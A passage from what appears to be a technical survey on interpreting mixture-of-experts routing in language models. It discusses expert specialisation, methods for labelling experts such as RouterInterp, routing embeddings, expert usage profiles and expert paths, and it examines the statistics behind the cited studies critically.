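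A second experiment used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a simulated science laboratory. A sparse autoencoder trained on the vectors that enter the router of layer 7 had a feature that was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and "attempt". The model sent most of these tokens to the same few experts, which the paper took as evidence that experts specialise by kind of thought. But two of those experts, 89 and 138, were also strongly associated with "reactor" and "microscope", both objects in the laboratory, so they may simply run often on this text.

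### Languages, and experts that run for every subject

Language clearly affects routing. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Bandarkar and colleagues compared the routing weights of texts in many languages with those of their English translations. Similar languages had similar routing. Translations were routed most alike in the middle layers, while routing in the early and late layers was more specific to each language. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) largely confirms both findings.

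Some researchers label individual experts by language. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), Chen and colleagues find the experts that run most often for each language. They call one of these experts exclusive to a language if that language dominates its use, and shared otherwise.

Lasy and colleagues object that an expert that often runs on Spanish text may have many other roles. Suppose that 2% of all tokens are Spanish and that an expert runs on 80% of Spanish tokens and 11% of all others. The expert is about seven times as likely to run on a Spanish token as on any other, yet only about 13% of the tokens it processes are Spanish. If we know only that the expert ran on a token, that token is therefore probably not Spanish.

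Other experts run for nearly every subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls them a "standing committee". To identify them, it groups the subjects of the MMLU benchmark into nine domains, ranks each layer's experts by their average routing weight in each domain, and keeps those that reach the top k in more than 80% of the domains. From these it picks the experts that best combine a high average rank with low variation between domains.

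Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick summarise this and related work as showing that a compact group of experts, or "committee", receives most of the routing weight in every domain, while some of the remaining experts respond to the subject. They suggest that the committee reflects what the inputs have in common, possibly their syntax. MMLU questions are short and share a multiple-choice format, so the committee may partly consist of experts that specialise in exam questions. Load balancing does not rule out such a group, because it evens out the use of experts over the training data, not over any particular benchmark.

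### One domain or many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues propose two competing hypotheses about whether a single label can describe an expert. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, these categories are related. An expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and "medicine" would be a fair label. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, the categories are unrelated, and no single label fits.

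They give two reasons to expect a single expert to be selected for unrelated categories of input. First, an expert can apply different operations to different inputs, and these operations interfere less if their triggers rarely occur together. For example, bruises and diodes seldom appear in the same token's context, whereas anatomy and disease often do. Second, load balancing over small batches scatters related tokens across many experts. It is uncertain how strongly this second reason applies to the models they studied, because OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens and OpenAI has not published the batch size of gpt-oss.

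To test the hypotheses, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. If the features were random and the clusters equal in size, they would occupy on average

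50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters

The experts' features occupied 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random features, but much too varied for one narrow label. The prediction of exactly one cluster is strict, since a broad domain such as medicine could easily span several of the 50. If the clusters differ in size, random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 of them, and the experts would be closer to chance than a comparison with 16.6 implies.

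Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from one source by that source's share of the whole collection. An expert specialized in one subject would have a ratio far above 1 for that subject and near 0 for the others. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had ratios well above 1 for program code or scientific papers.

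The subject of a text is easier to identify from its use of many experts than from the selection of a single one. Wang and colleagues compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones in five models. Texts with similar average hidden states had similar expert usage profiles, and two texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than two from the same collection. Many small preferences can therefore add up to a recognisable profile even if hardly any expert can be accurately labelled with a subject.

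### How RouterInterp describes an expert

RouterInterp, the method Lasy and colleagues' paper is named after, builds an expert's description from many features. It first finds the features that most affect the expert's selection, using a margin equal to the expert's logit minus the k-th highest logit among the other experts. The margin is positive if the expert is selected and negative if not. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 3 and two selected experts, the margins are 1, −1 and 2.

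The contribution of feature f to the margin mᵢ of expert i is approximately

c = z_f (d_f · ∇mᵢ)

where z_f is the strength of the feature on this token, d_f its direction in the hidden state and ∇mᵢ the gradient of the margin. This estimates how much the margin would fall if the feature were absent. The method averages the positive contributions over tokens for which the expert runs, and subtracts the same average over tokens for which it does not. A feature that pushes towards the expert in both cases therefore gets a low score. Each feature goes to at most one expert, and each expert keeps its 45 highest-scoring features.

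For each feature, the next step collects two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the expert runs and one where it does not. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then reads all the sets, grouped by feature, and writes a single description of when the expert runs. The contrast between the sets helps the model identify what additional context is needed for the expert to run.

The description of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers words for bruises and other injuries, code and technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert responds to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

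To score a description, a second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses it to predict whether the expert ran in each of 100 new passages. The expert ran in 15 of them, and the tokens it processed are highlighted. The other 85, where it never ran, have random tokens highlighted. For each passage, GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether at least one highlighted token, read in context, fits the description.

RouterInterp's descriptions achieved an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lists of the 100 tokens most often associated with each expert achieved 0.30 and 0.34. The results for gpt-oss-20b show how much each kind of evidence contributed:

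| Basis of the prediction | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| "Active" for every passage | 0.26 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 |
| Language model's summary of frequent token pairs | 0.42 |
| Language model's summary of whole passages | 0.42 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 |

Token lists are therefore barely better than always giving the same answer. Summaries of token pairs tended to be too narrow, with a recall of 0.59, while summaries of whole passages tended to be too broad, with a precision of 0.30. RouterInterp had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. Its descriptions capture part of what triggers an expert, but more than half of the passages they pick out do not trigger it.

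Part of the difficulty is that a readable description has to leave so much out. Lasy and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the feature activations themselves to predict the selected experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. The macro-F1 was 0.19 with only the strongest feature of each token and 0.73 with all 128 active features. Adding features to a description lengthens it steadily but improves the score less and less. Going from 25 to 45 features per expert added about 90 tokens and raised the score by only 0.03.

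The scores also depend on a language model's judgement. In a check on 150 passages for 25 experts, the model agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Labels for an expert's strongest effects

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic about labels. They first examined the experts' neurons, the individual numbers an expert computes on the way to its output. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, probes needed fewer neurons to detect a concept in an expert than in an ordinary feed-forward network. OLMoE outperformed a related dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

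This suggests that neurons in experts are less polysemantic, but the comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in one respect. It uses the best layer for each concept and, in mixture-of-experts models, also the best expert, so these models have many more candidates. It also tests each expert only on the tokens routed to it. This can change the proportion of positive examples, which affects F1.

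Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They reasoned that a selected expert may still contribute very little, so they ranked passages by the peak size of the expert's weighted output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖, where gᵢ is the gate weight and Eᵢ(h) the output of expert i. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from the 20 top-ranked passages and the three words that the expert's output promoted most at each peak. In a separate call, a language model used the label to distinguish 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were. Most labels achieved an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded 0.9.

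The experts' labels describe narrow tasks more often than subjects. One OLMoE expert in layer 1 completes chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine", and another in layer 15 closes LaTeX brackets. A third, in layer 4, is closer to a subject specialist because it mostly handles patents and legal citations. A Qwen3-30B-A3B expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

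The researchers also tested whether labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote sentences in which the expert, according to its label, should run at one word and promote another. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert for idioms should run at the last "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the eight largest. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time.

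OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so being among the eight largest contributors requires little more than being selected. An expert picked at random would not run for 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% figure for the other sentences is no better than chance. The useful result is that experts usually ran where their labels predicted, and some were the largest contributors.

Herbst and colleagues also compared the words that each expert promotes with the average for its layer, after sorting the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. In late layers, the experts differed from the average much more when the clusters were fine. Herbst and colleagues take this to mean that experts specialise in narrow tasks. But splitting clusters can never decrease their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, so part of the increase comes from the finer clustering itself.

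### Why the scores of the two methods differ

An F1 above 0.8 is not directly comparable with RouterInterp's 0.49 or 0.60, because the tests differ in difficulty. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "active" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. With 15 positive passages in 100, the same strategy gives a precision of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26.

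The proportion of positive passages also affects the F1 score of good labels. Suppose a label matches 80% of the positive passages and 20% of the negative ones. With 10 of each, it matches 8 positives and 2 negatives, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it matches 12 positives and 17 negatives, and its F1 falls to 0.55. By the same arithmetic, RouterInterp's average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b would correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.72 in a balanced test.

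The test used by Herbst and colleagues was also easier because they drew the positive passages from those in which the expert had its strongest effect, and because their scorer accepted a rough fit. The scorer used by Lasy and colleagues rejected passages that merely shared a word with the description. When Lasy and colleagues applied Herbst and colleagues' labelling method in their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The labels for 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

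The test favours RouterInterp in turn, because it is about when an expert runs, while the method of Herbst and colleagues describes where an expert has the most effect. Their labels may well be accurate for those cases, but they cannot cover everything an average expert does. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so an expert processes 6% of all tokens on average, and Iranian districts make up far less of any ordinary text. A person reading a routing record usually sees an ordinary selection, so the broader and less accurate descriptions are the relevant ones for that purpose.

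### Patterns that resist interpretation

Routing records might not be easy to interpret even with a good set of labels. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report three counterintuitive patterns. For the first, they took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems by 60 reasoning models, fed them into three mixture-of-experts models, and recorded which experts processed them. For each text, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of all selections. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common would have an overlap of 60%.

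Expert use overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, roughly the same as between one model's solutions to different problems. It overlapped far more between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. The way a model writes therefore affects expert use about as much as the problem it is solving. All the problems were competition mathematics, so the result is consistent with expert use differing between mathematical and general text, but it shows that expert use is a poor guide to finer differences in content.

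Routing on a prompt does not predict routing on the answer, so an expert usage profile taken from the prompt alone cannot represent the whole exchange. The instruction-tuned model Ling-mini was tested on pairs of related requests, such as explaining one concept in plain or in mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical while the model read the two prompts in a pair, which is unsurprising because the requests were closely matched. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

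The third pattern appears in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, which used nearly identical experts while reading a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. When researchers removed all but the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10%. They had chosen those 12 using a single handwritten paragraph. Once the model began its answer, it used different experts for the two inputs, and the missing experts mattered much more.

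Wang and colleagues suspect that the final layers are already preparing the opening words of the answer, which are nearly the same for every prompt in gpt-oss. Removing the markers that frame a conversation reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which produces no separate chain of reasoning, showed no comparable collapse. In such layers, the selection of an expert may reflect what the model is about to write more than the text it has just read.

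### Routers designed to be readable

Some researchers try to make routing easier to interpret by changing the router. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert a learned vector called an anchor and score it by the angle between the anchor and the token's hidden state:

rᵢ = τ (h · aᵢ) / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

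Here h is the router's usual input, aᵢ the anchor of expert i, and τ a learned number that controls how strongly the router favours the best match. The anchors' lengths no longer affect the routing. In the earlier example, with h = (2, 1, 0, 3) and the three router rows as anchors, the cosines are 0.53, 0.27 and 0.57. The router still selects experts 3 and 1, but with τ = 10 their gate weights are 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.73 and 0.27.

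In small four-layer models with 256 experts per layer, trained on Wikipedia text, the cosine router had a perplexity of 12.57 against 12.45 for a linear router under one training schedule, and 12.52 against 12.57 under another. Replacing the linear router with a cosine router therefore did little or no harm to quality.

The experts were also about equally coherent under both routers. Three language models rated the coherence of 2,041 experts from each expert's ten most characteristic tokens, and the average difference between the two routers was less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The raters classed 44% to 54% of the experts as syntactic, dealing with punctuation, word endings or function words, and 18% to 37% as semantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training procedure determines how experts specialise.

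Proponents of cosine routing see it as transparent because anyone can inspect the similarity behind each choice of expert. A linear router is almost as easy to inspect, since its logits are dot products between the hidden state and the rows of the router's weight matrix. A similarity explains a choice only if the expert's anchor, the vector that the hidden state is compared with, has a recognisable meaning. In one example sentence, "film" went to an expert whose typical tokens include "film" and "movie", and "December" went to an expert for the names of months. But "reviews" went to an expert associated with a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign.

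Simplifying the experts does not always give each one a clear theme. In the model that Ternovtsii and Bilak used for the "bank" test, each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one back. They inspected the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most. About 15% of the experts had one clear theme, such as European capitals or small numbers, while 65% were moderately polysemantic.

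## Combining routing across layers into one representation

Most experts respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so the selection of one expert is weak evidence of what a token is about. Combining selections from several layers can narrow the possibilities. For example, if one layer sends a token to an expert for injuries and electronic components, and the next layer sends it to an expert for injuries and brand names, the token probably has to do with an injury.

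Researchers combine layers in four main ways. The table gives the size of each resulting representation for OLMoE, which has 16 layers and selects 8 of 64 experts in each.

| Representation | Input | Output for OLMoE | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated logits | Router logits of one token in every layer | 1,024 numbers | Whatever no router reads from the hidden states |
| Routing embedding | Routing weights of one token in every layer | 1,024 numbers | Also the offset common to all logits of a layer |
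| Expert usage profile | Selected experts of all tokens in a text | 1,024 frequencies | Also all scores, the order of the tokens, and which experts ran for the same token |
| Expert path | Top-scoring expert of one token in every layer | 16 expert numbers | All scores and the other seven selected experts |

### The routing embedding

An embedding is a vector that represents a text, ideally so that similar texts have similar vectors. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free*, build one by joining the routing weights of all layers end to end:

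e = [p⁽¹⁾; p⁽²⁾; …; p⁽ᴸ⁾]

Here p⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of one token's routing weights over all experts in layer l, and L is the number of layers with routers. If the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 in the first layer and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 in the second, the routing embedding is (0.24, 0.09, 0.67, 0.10, 0.60, 0.30).

Its length is the number of experts per layer times the number of layers, so it can be shorter or longer than a hidden state:

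| Model | Layers × experts | Routing embedding | One hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 × 32 | 768 | 2,880 |
| OLMoE | 16 × 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 × 60 | 1,440 | 2,048 |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 40 × 62 | 2,480 | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 × 128 | 6,144 | 2,048 |

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng instead join router logits after subtracting each layer's mean logit. With a softmax router, these centred logits contain the same information as the routing weights, because taking the logarithm of each weight and subtracting the mean logarithm recovers the centred logits.

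The two vectors still behave differently because the softmax turns low scores into weights near zero. If three experts have logits 2, −5 and 3, lowering the second logit to −8 changes that expert's routing weight from about 0.0002 to 0.00001, which barely affects the similarity between two routing embeddings. A linear probe on the logits can use the full difference of 3. Logits therefore suit a probe that draws on the scores of unselected experts, while routing weights mostly reflect which experts scored highest. Logits can also vary more in one layer than in another, so Wang and colleagues rescale every input to the same spread before fitting the probe.

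### How to measure similarity

Researchers usually compare two routing embeddings by cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Routing weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1, and even unrelated texts can score well above 0.

When router weights from several layers are joined into one vector, the layers that concentrate their weight on a few experts influence the cosine most. Suppose the first layer gives one text the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another text (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), while the second layer gives both texts (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The cosine is 0.11 for the first layer and 1 for the second. For the joined vectors it is 0.37, much closer to the first layer's value because that layer's weights form a longer vector. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) computes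 the cosine for each layer and averages the results, so every layer counts equally. In the example, this average is 0.56.

Another option is to compare sets of top experts by their Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. *The Illusion of Specialization* does this for the subject domains of the MMLU benchmark and finds an average similarity of 0.87 in OLMoE. Two sets of eight experts with seven in common have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains share at least seven of their top eight experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same average, but its lowest similarity is 0.53.

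These figures partly reflect how the researchers built the sets. They averaged the routing weights over all questions in a domain before ranking the experts, which removes the variation between questions. They also recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, such as "Answer:", and routing for an identical final token would be similar whatever the subject.

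Experts that run for almost every text raise all of these measures. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng correct for this by subtracting an expert's overall selection rate from its rate during one kind of reasoning step. They did this for each of six datasets and compared the resulting profiles in layer 12 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Profiles for the same kind of step correlated at 0.73 between datasets, and profiles for different kinds correlated at −0.11.

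### Which tokens and which layers to use

A router produces one set of scores per token, so representing a whole text requires a rule to combine these sets or choose one. Li and Zhou use only the last token's scores, which did better in their sentence-similarity tests than an average over all tokens. Attention lets the last token draw on the whole text, while an average also includes the first tokens, which reflect very little of it.

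The advantage of the last token was absent when Wang, Fayyaz and Peng predicted the kind of reasoning step from the logits of one layer. These steps are sentences or clauses with a median length of 16 tokens:

| How the tokens of a step are combined | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Average of the logits | 0.708 |
| Last token only | 0.702 |
| Highest value of each logit | 0.682 |
| Average of separate predictions for each token | 0.613 |
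| Majority vote over the tokens | 0.608 |

Averaging the logits before classifying worked much better than classifying each token and combining the predictions. The passage length or the task may explain the difference from Li and Zhou's result. Every token in a reasoning step shares that step's type, so each can contribute evidence, while the meaning of a sentence may become clear only at its end.

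The first token of a text often has a hidden state with extremely large values, which would dominate an average over tokens. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore scale every hidden state to length one before averaging. Routing weights do not need this step because each token's weights always sum to one.

Adding layers helps only up to a point. In tests by Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, router logits from nine layers predicted the kind of step better than those from one layer, with a token-level score of 0.659. Using 11, 13 and 15 layers slightly lowered that score to 0.656, 0.655 and 0.653, respectively. The layers chosen also have to suit the property under study, since early routers respond more to the token itself and later ones more to context.

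### Expert usage profiles

An expert usage profile describes a whole text by how often each expert runs:

s(l, e) = A(l, e) / Σⱼ A(l, j)

A(l, e) is the number of tokens for which expert e of layer l runs. If the router selects k experts for each of T tokens, the counts for a layer sum to kT. Dividing each count by that sum gives frequencies that add up to one in each layer. Concatenating the frequencies from all layers gives a vector of the same length as the routing embedding.

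A profile does not show which experts processed the same token. Consider a model with two layers of two experts that selects one expert per layer, and two texts of two tokens each:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Expert 1, then expert 1 | Expert 1, then expert 2 |
| Second token | Expert 2, then expert 2 | Expert 2, then expert 1 |
| Usage profile | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

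The two texts have identical profiles but no expert path in common. For example, if the first layer's experts handle nouns and verbs, and the second layer's handle law and medicine, text A contains a legal noun and a medical verb, while text B contains a medical noun and a legal verb. Averaging routing weights over tokens also loses the information about which experts in different layers processed the same token.

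Profiles of short texts are also noisy. Suppose a router picks k of n experts completely at random for each token. The cosine similarity between the profiles of two texts with T tokens each is then about

T / (T + n/k − 1)

For OLMoE, n/k is 8, so random routing gives profiles with a similarity of about 0.82 for texts of 32 tokens and 0.99 for texts of 1,000. A similarity of 0.9 therefore means little unless we know how long the texts were.

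Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that as they copied each input more times, up to 12, texts from different domains used increasingly similar experts, until their expert use was almost as similar as that of texts from the same domain. They attribute this to repetition strengthening a component that the hidden states of all tokens share.

### Why expert numbers have no meaning outside their layer

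Tran, Bui and colleagues (*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, 2025) prove that reordering a layer's experts leaves its output unchanged, as long as the router's rows are reordered to match and no scores are tied. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 3, swapping experts 1 and 3 gives logits 3, 1 and 2. The same two networks run with the same gate weights, but each now has the other's number. A layer with 64 experts has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings. Training starts from random values, so the ordering a model ends up with is arbitrary.

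Expert numbering is arbitrary, so the cosine between the routing embeddings of two separately trained models is meaningless, even if both have 16 layers of 64 experts. For the same reason, a classifier trained on one model's routing will not work on the other's. Similarities between texts within each model are safer to compare, because renumbering a model's experts reorders both texts' embeddings in the same way and leaves their cosine unchanged. A researcher can therefore check whether pairs of texts with similar routing in one model also have similar routing in the other.

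The same problem arises between the layers of one model. *TAG-MoE* (2026), which proposes a task-aware router for generative models, summarises an input by averaging its routing scores over tokens and layers. In a model the size of OLMoE, averaging over layers would reduce 1,024 numbers to 64. An input that favours expert 1 in the first layer and expert 2 in the second could then have the same average as an input that favours them the other way round, even though these are four different networks. The average is informative only if training gives related roles to experts that have the same number in different layers.

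Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, match the experts of neighbouring layers after training. They count how many tokens each expert in one layer shares with each expert in the next, find the one-to-one pairing with the most shared tokens, and renumber the second layer so that paired experts have the same number. After this renumbering, 62% of tokens in a standard model with 24 layers of 16 experts kept the same top expert number from one layer to the next. Chance would give about 6%, or somewhat more after matching, so many experts in this model have a rough counterpart in the next layer. The figure was 86% when each block of four layers shared one router, which gives the expert numbers a common basis from the start.

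### Routing signatures of four kinds of task

Avinash tested whether usage profiles, which he calls routing signatures, differ between tasks. He gave the instruction-tuned version of OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 each on programming, mathematics, story writing and factual questions. The model generated 32 tokens for each prompt. He then joined the expert frequencies of all 16 layers into a signature of 1,024 numbers.

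The average similarity was 0.84 between prompts of the same category and 0.62 between prompts of different categories. Similarity between categories varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so some pairs of prompts from different categories were as similar as pairs from the same category. The categories differed least in the early layers and most around layer 13.

A logistic regression trained on the signatures identified the category of 74 of 80 prompts it had not seen in training (92.5%), compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy varied by 6.1 percentage points between the five test groups. Each group had only 16 prompts, so a single prompt changes its score by about six points.

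Avinash compared these similarities with two baselines. The permutation baseline randomly shuffles the expert assignments within each layer. Avinash reports that the real differences exceed this baseline but gives no figure. The load-balancing baseline simulates random selection with the same number of selections per layer. Signatures from the same category were more similar than this baseline, and signatures from different categories were less similar.

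The second baseline rises with text length. For 32 tokens, the formula above gives about 0.82, just below the 0.84 for prompts of the same category. With much longer texts, the baseline would approach 1, and no real pair of texts could exceed it by much. Comparing 0.84 with 0.62 is more informative because it involves texts of roughly the same length.

Both baselines test whether routing is random, but not whether it follows the task or only the words. Differences in vocabulary or prompt format could explain the entire result. Programs contain brackets and indentation, stories contain names and past-tense verbs, and OLMoE's expert choices are partly predictable from token identity alone. Prompts in one category may also share an opening such as "Write a function that". A classifier that counted words might do just as well on these 80 prompts, but the study doesn't include one.

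The stronger separation in later layers is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the token's own embedding has less direct influence on routing there. However, a later layer can detect from the wording that a text is Python code without representing the task itself. A better test would use the same vocabulary for different tasks, such as writing a program that manages a library, writing a story about that library and calculating its late fees.

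The result is compatible with Lasy and colleagues' finding that most experts in gpt-oss-20b have weak preferences for particular sources of text, because a classifier can add up many small differences among 1,024 frequencies.

### Expert paths

An expert path lists a token's top-scoring expert in each layer. Models usually run several experts per layer, so the path omits most of the computation. But it gives each token a single label, which makes it easy to collect all tokens with the same path.

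Long paths are difficult to use because they hardly ever repeat. The standard model of Gu and colleagues has 16²⁴ possible paths, or about 10²⁹, and they found 6.26 million different paths among 7.18 million tokens. Any routing would cluster these tokens into a small fraction of the possible paths, as Gu and colleagues describe, because 7.18 million tokens can't occupy more than 7.18 million paths.

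Their measure of how widely tokens spread over paths has a similar limit. The entropy of the observed paths was 22.2 bits, equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common paths. If every token had its own path, the entropy would be 22.8 bits, so the measured value is close to the maximum for a sample of this size and would probably rise with more text.

Some paths recur often enough to examine. Gu and colleagues show examples of paths that mostly process punctuation, personal names, verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. They found such paths in both the standard model and the one with shared routers.

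Many of the rarer distinctions between paths may have little effect on the model's performance. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with shared routers for 5,000 steps, identified its most common paths, and allowed only those for the rest of training. The model averaged 48.9% on a set of benchmarks with 500 paths and 46.2% with 10, compared with 48.7% without the restriction.

Paths are also fragile, because a change in any layer produces a different path. If a small change in wording leaves each layer's top expert unchanged 95% of the time, independently of the other layers, a 24-layer path stays the same only 29% of the time, compared with 63% for a nine-layer path. Shorter paths therefore repeat more often and are less sensitive to small changes in wording.

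### Grouping tokens by their path

Ye and colleagues argued that expert paths are monosemantic even though single experts are not. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose top experts matched at every layer from 8 to 16.

The groups that Ye and colleagues show combine different words with related meanings, often across languages. One contains "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood lipids, and a third contains the brand names Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald. They describe these as typical of thousands of groups, but do not measure how coherent the groups with identical paths are.

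The measurements come from the earlier clustering experiment, which uses clusters instead of expert choices to include the parts of the hidden state that do not affect the router. Each group contains tokens that fell into the same cluster in all nine layers. Ten samples from a group contained an average of 4.3 different tokens for the router-visible part, 1.1 for the router-blind part, and 1.4 for the full hidden state.

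The counts require no judgement, but tokens that differ only in a leading space or capital letter usually count as different, so 4.3 tokens may amount to fewer than 4.3 different words.

The evidence that tokens in a group share a function comes from an automated check of how interpretable the group is. A high count of distinct tokens would not be enough, because ten tokens picked at random would nearly all differ. At least 95% of the groups passed the check in all three cases. Groups of repeated words are easy to describe, so their high pass rate is unsurprising, and the result for the router-visible part matters most. That result would be more convincing if human raters had confirmed it and if the check had rejected groups of random tokens.

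The experiment also does not separate the effect of the router from the effect of using so few directions. In gpt-oss-20b, the router-visible part spans 32 of 2,880 directions, and some other set of 32 might also obscure the identity of words while preserving their function. Clustering several such sets in the same way would show whether the router's directions are special.

In a different test, Ye and colleagues held the token constant. They plotted 500 paths of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, separated into three uses: before a type in program code, before a list or explanation, and between hours and minutes. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so they first reordered the experts in each layer to reduce crossing lines, and they used the same order for all three plots. The three sets of paths look clearly different.

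The token is always a colon, so its identity cannot explain these differences, but the kind of text might. Type annotations occur only in code, and many of the clock times come from server logs, so the paths may separate code, prose and logs rather than three uses of the colon. Comparing colons that introduce lists with colons in clock times from the same emails would distinguish the two explanations.

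## Routing weights and hidden states as sentence embeddings

Li and Zhou introduced the routing embedding in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. They wanted good sentence embeddings from ordinary language models without further training, so they compared routing weights with hidden states from three open models on standard tests.

Without a prompt, routing weights did slightly better than hidden states in two models and clearly worse in the third. With a suitable prompt, hidden states did much better in two models. Combining the two signals gave the highest average score in every model. Li and Zhou conclude that the signals are complementary, but much of their evidence also has simpler explanations.

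### Embedding a sentence with a language model

Search systems use sentence embeddings to find documents close in meaning to a query, and other programs use them to group texts or detect duplicates. Developers usually train dedicated embedding models by pulling the vectors of matching texts together and pushing others apart.

An ordinary language model learns only to predict the next token, so a common shortcut is to use the last token's hidden state at the final layer as the sentence embedding. Li and Zhou argue that this state is biased towards the next token and may omit much of the input. For example, two unrelated sentences that could both continue with "However" may have similar final states.

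A prompt can turn this bias into an advantage. PromptEOL, a method by Jiang and colleagues from 2023, puts the sentence into the template

This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:

The embedding is the hidden state of the template's last token, from which the model would predict the next word, so the model does not have to generate that word. For a sentence about a match cancelled because of rain, likely next words include "postponed" and "weather", so the hidden state has to represent the gist of the sentence.

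### The tests

Li and Zhou took their tests from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which has 56 datasets of seven types according to *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025). They used 20 datasets and reported results for six types:

| Type | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Predict a label, such as the emotion in a text | Accuracy |
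| Clustering | Group texts by topic | V-measure |
| Pair classification | Tell whether two tweets mean the same | Average precision |
| Re-ranking | Put the best matches for a text first | Mean average precision |
| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Rank sentence pairs by closeness of meaning, as people did | Spearman's correlation |
| Summarisation | Rank summaries by quality, as people did | Spearman's correlation |

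All scores are multiplied by 100. Retrieval, the seventh task type and the closest to what a search engine does, is included in the description of the experiments but not in the results. The overall average weights each task type equally, so summarisation counts as much as all eight STS datasets together.

### Two ways to combine the signals

The three models were OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B, which has 28 layers with 64 experts each. For each text, Li and Zhou took the last token's routing embedding and the same token's hidden state from the final layer.

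They call the combination of the two MoEE, short for MoE Embedding, and tested two versions. One concatenates the hidden state and the routing embedding into a longer vector. The other computes a cosine similarity from each signal separately and adds them:

similarity = s_h + α s_r

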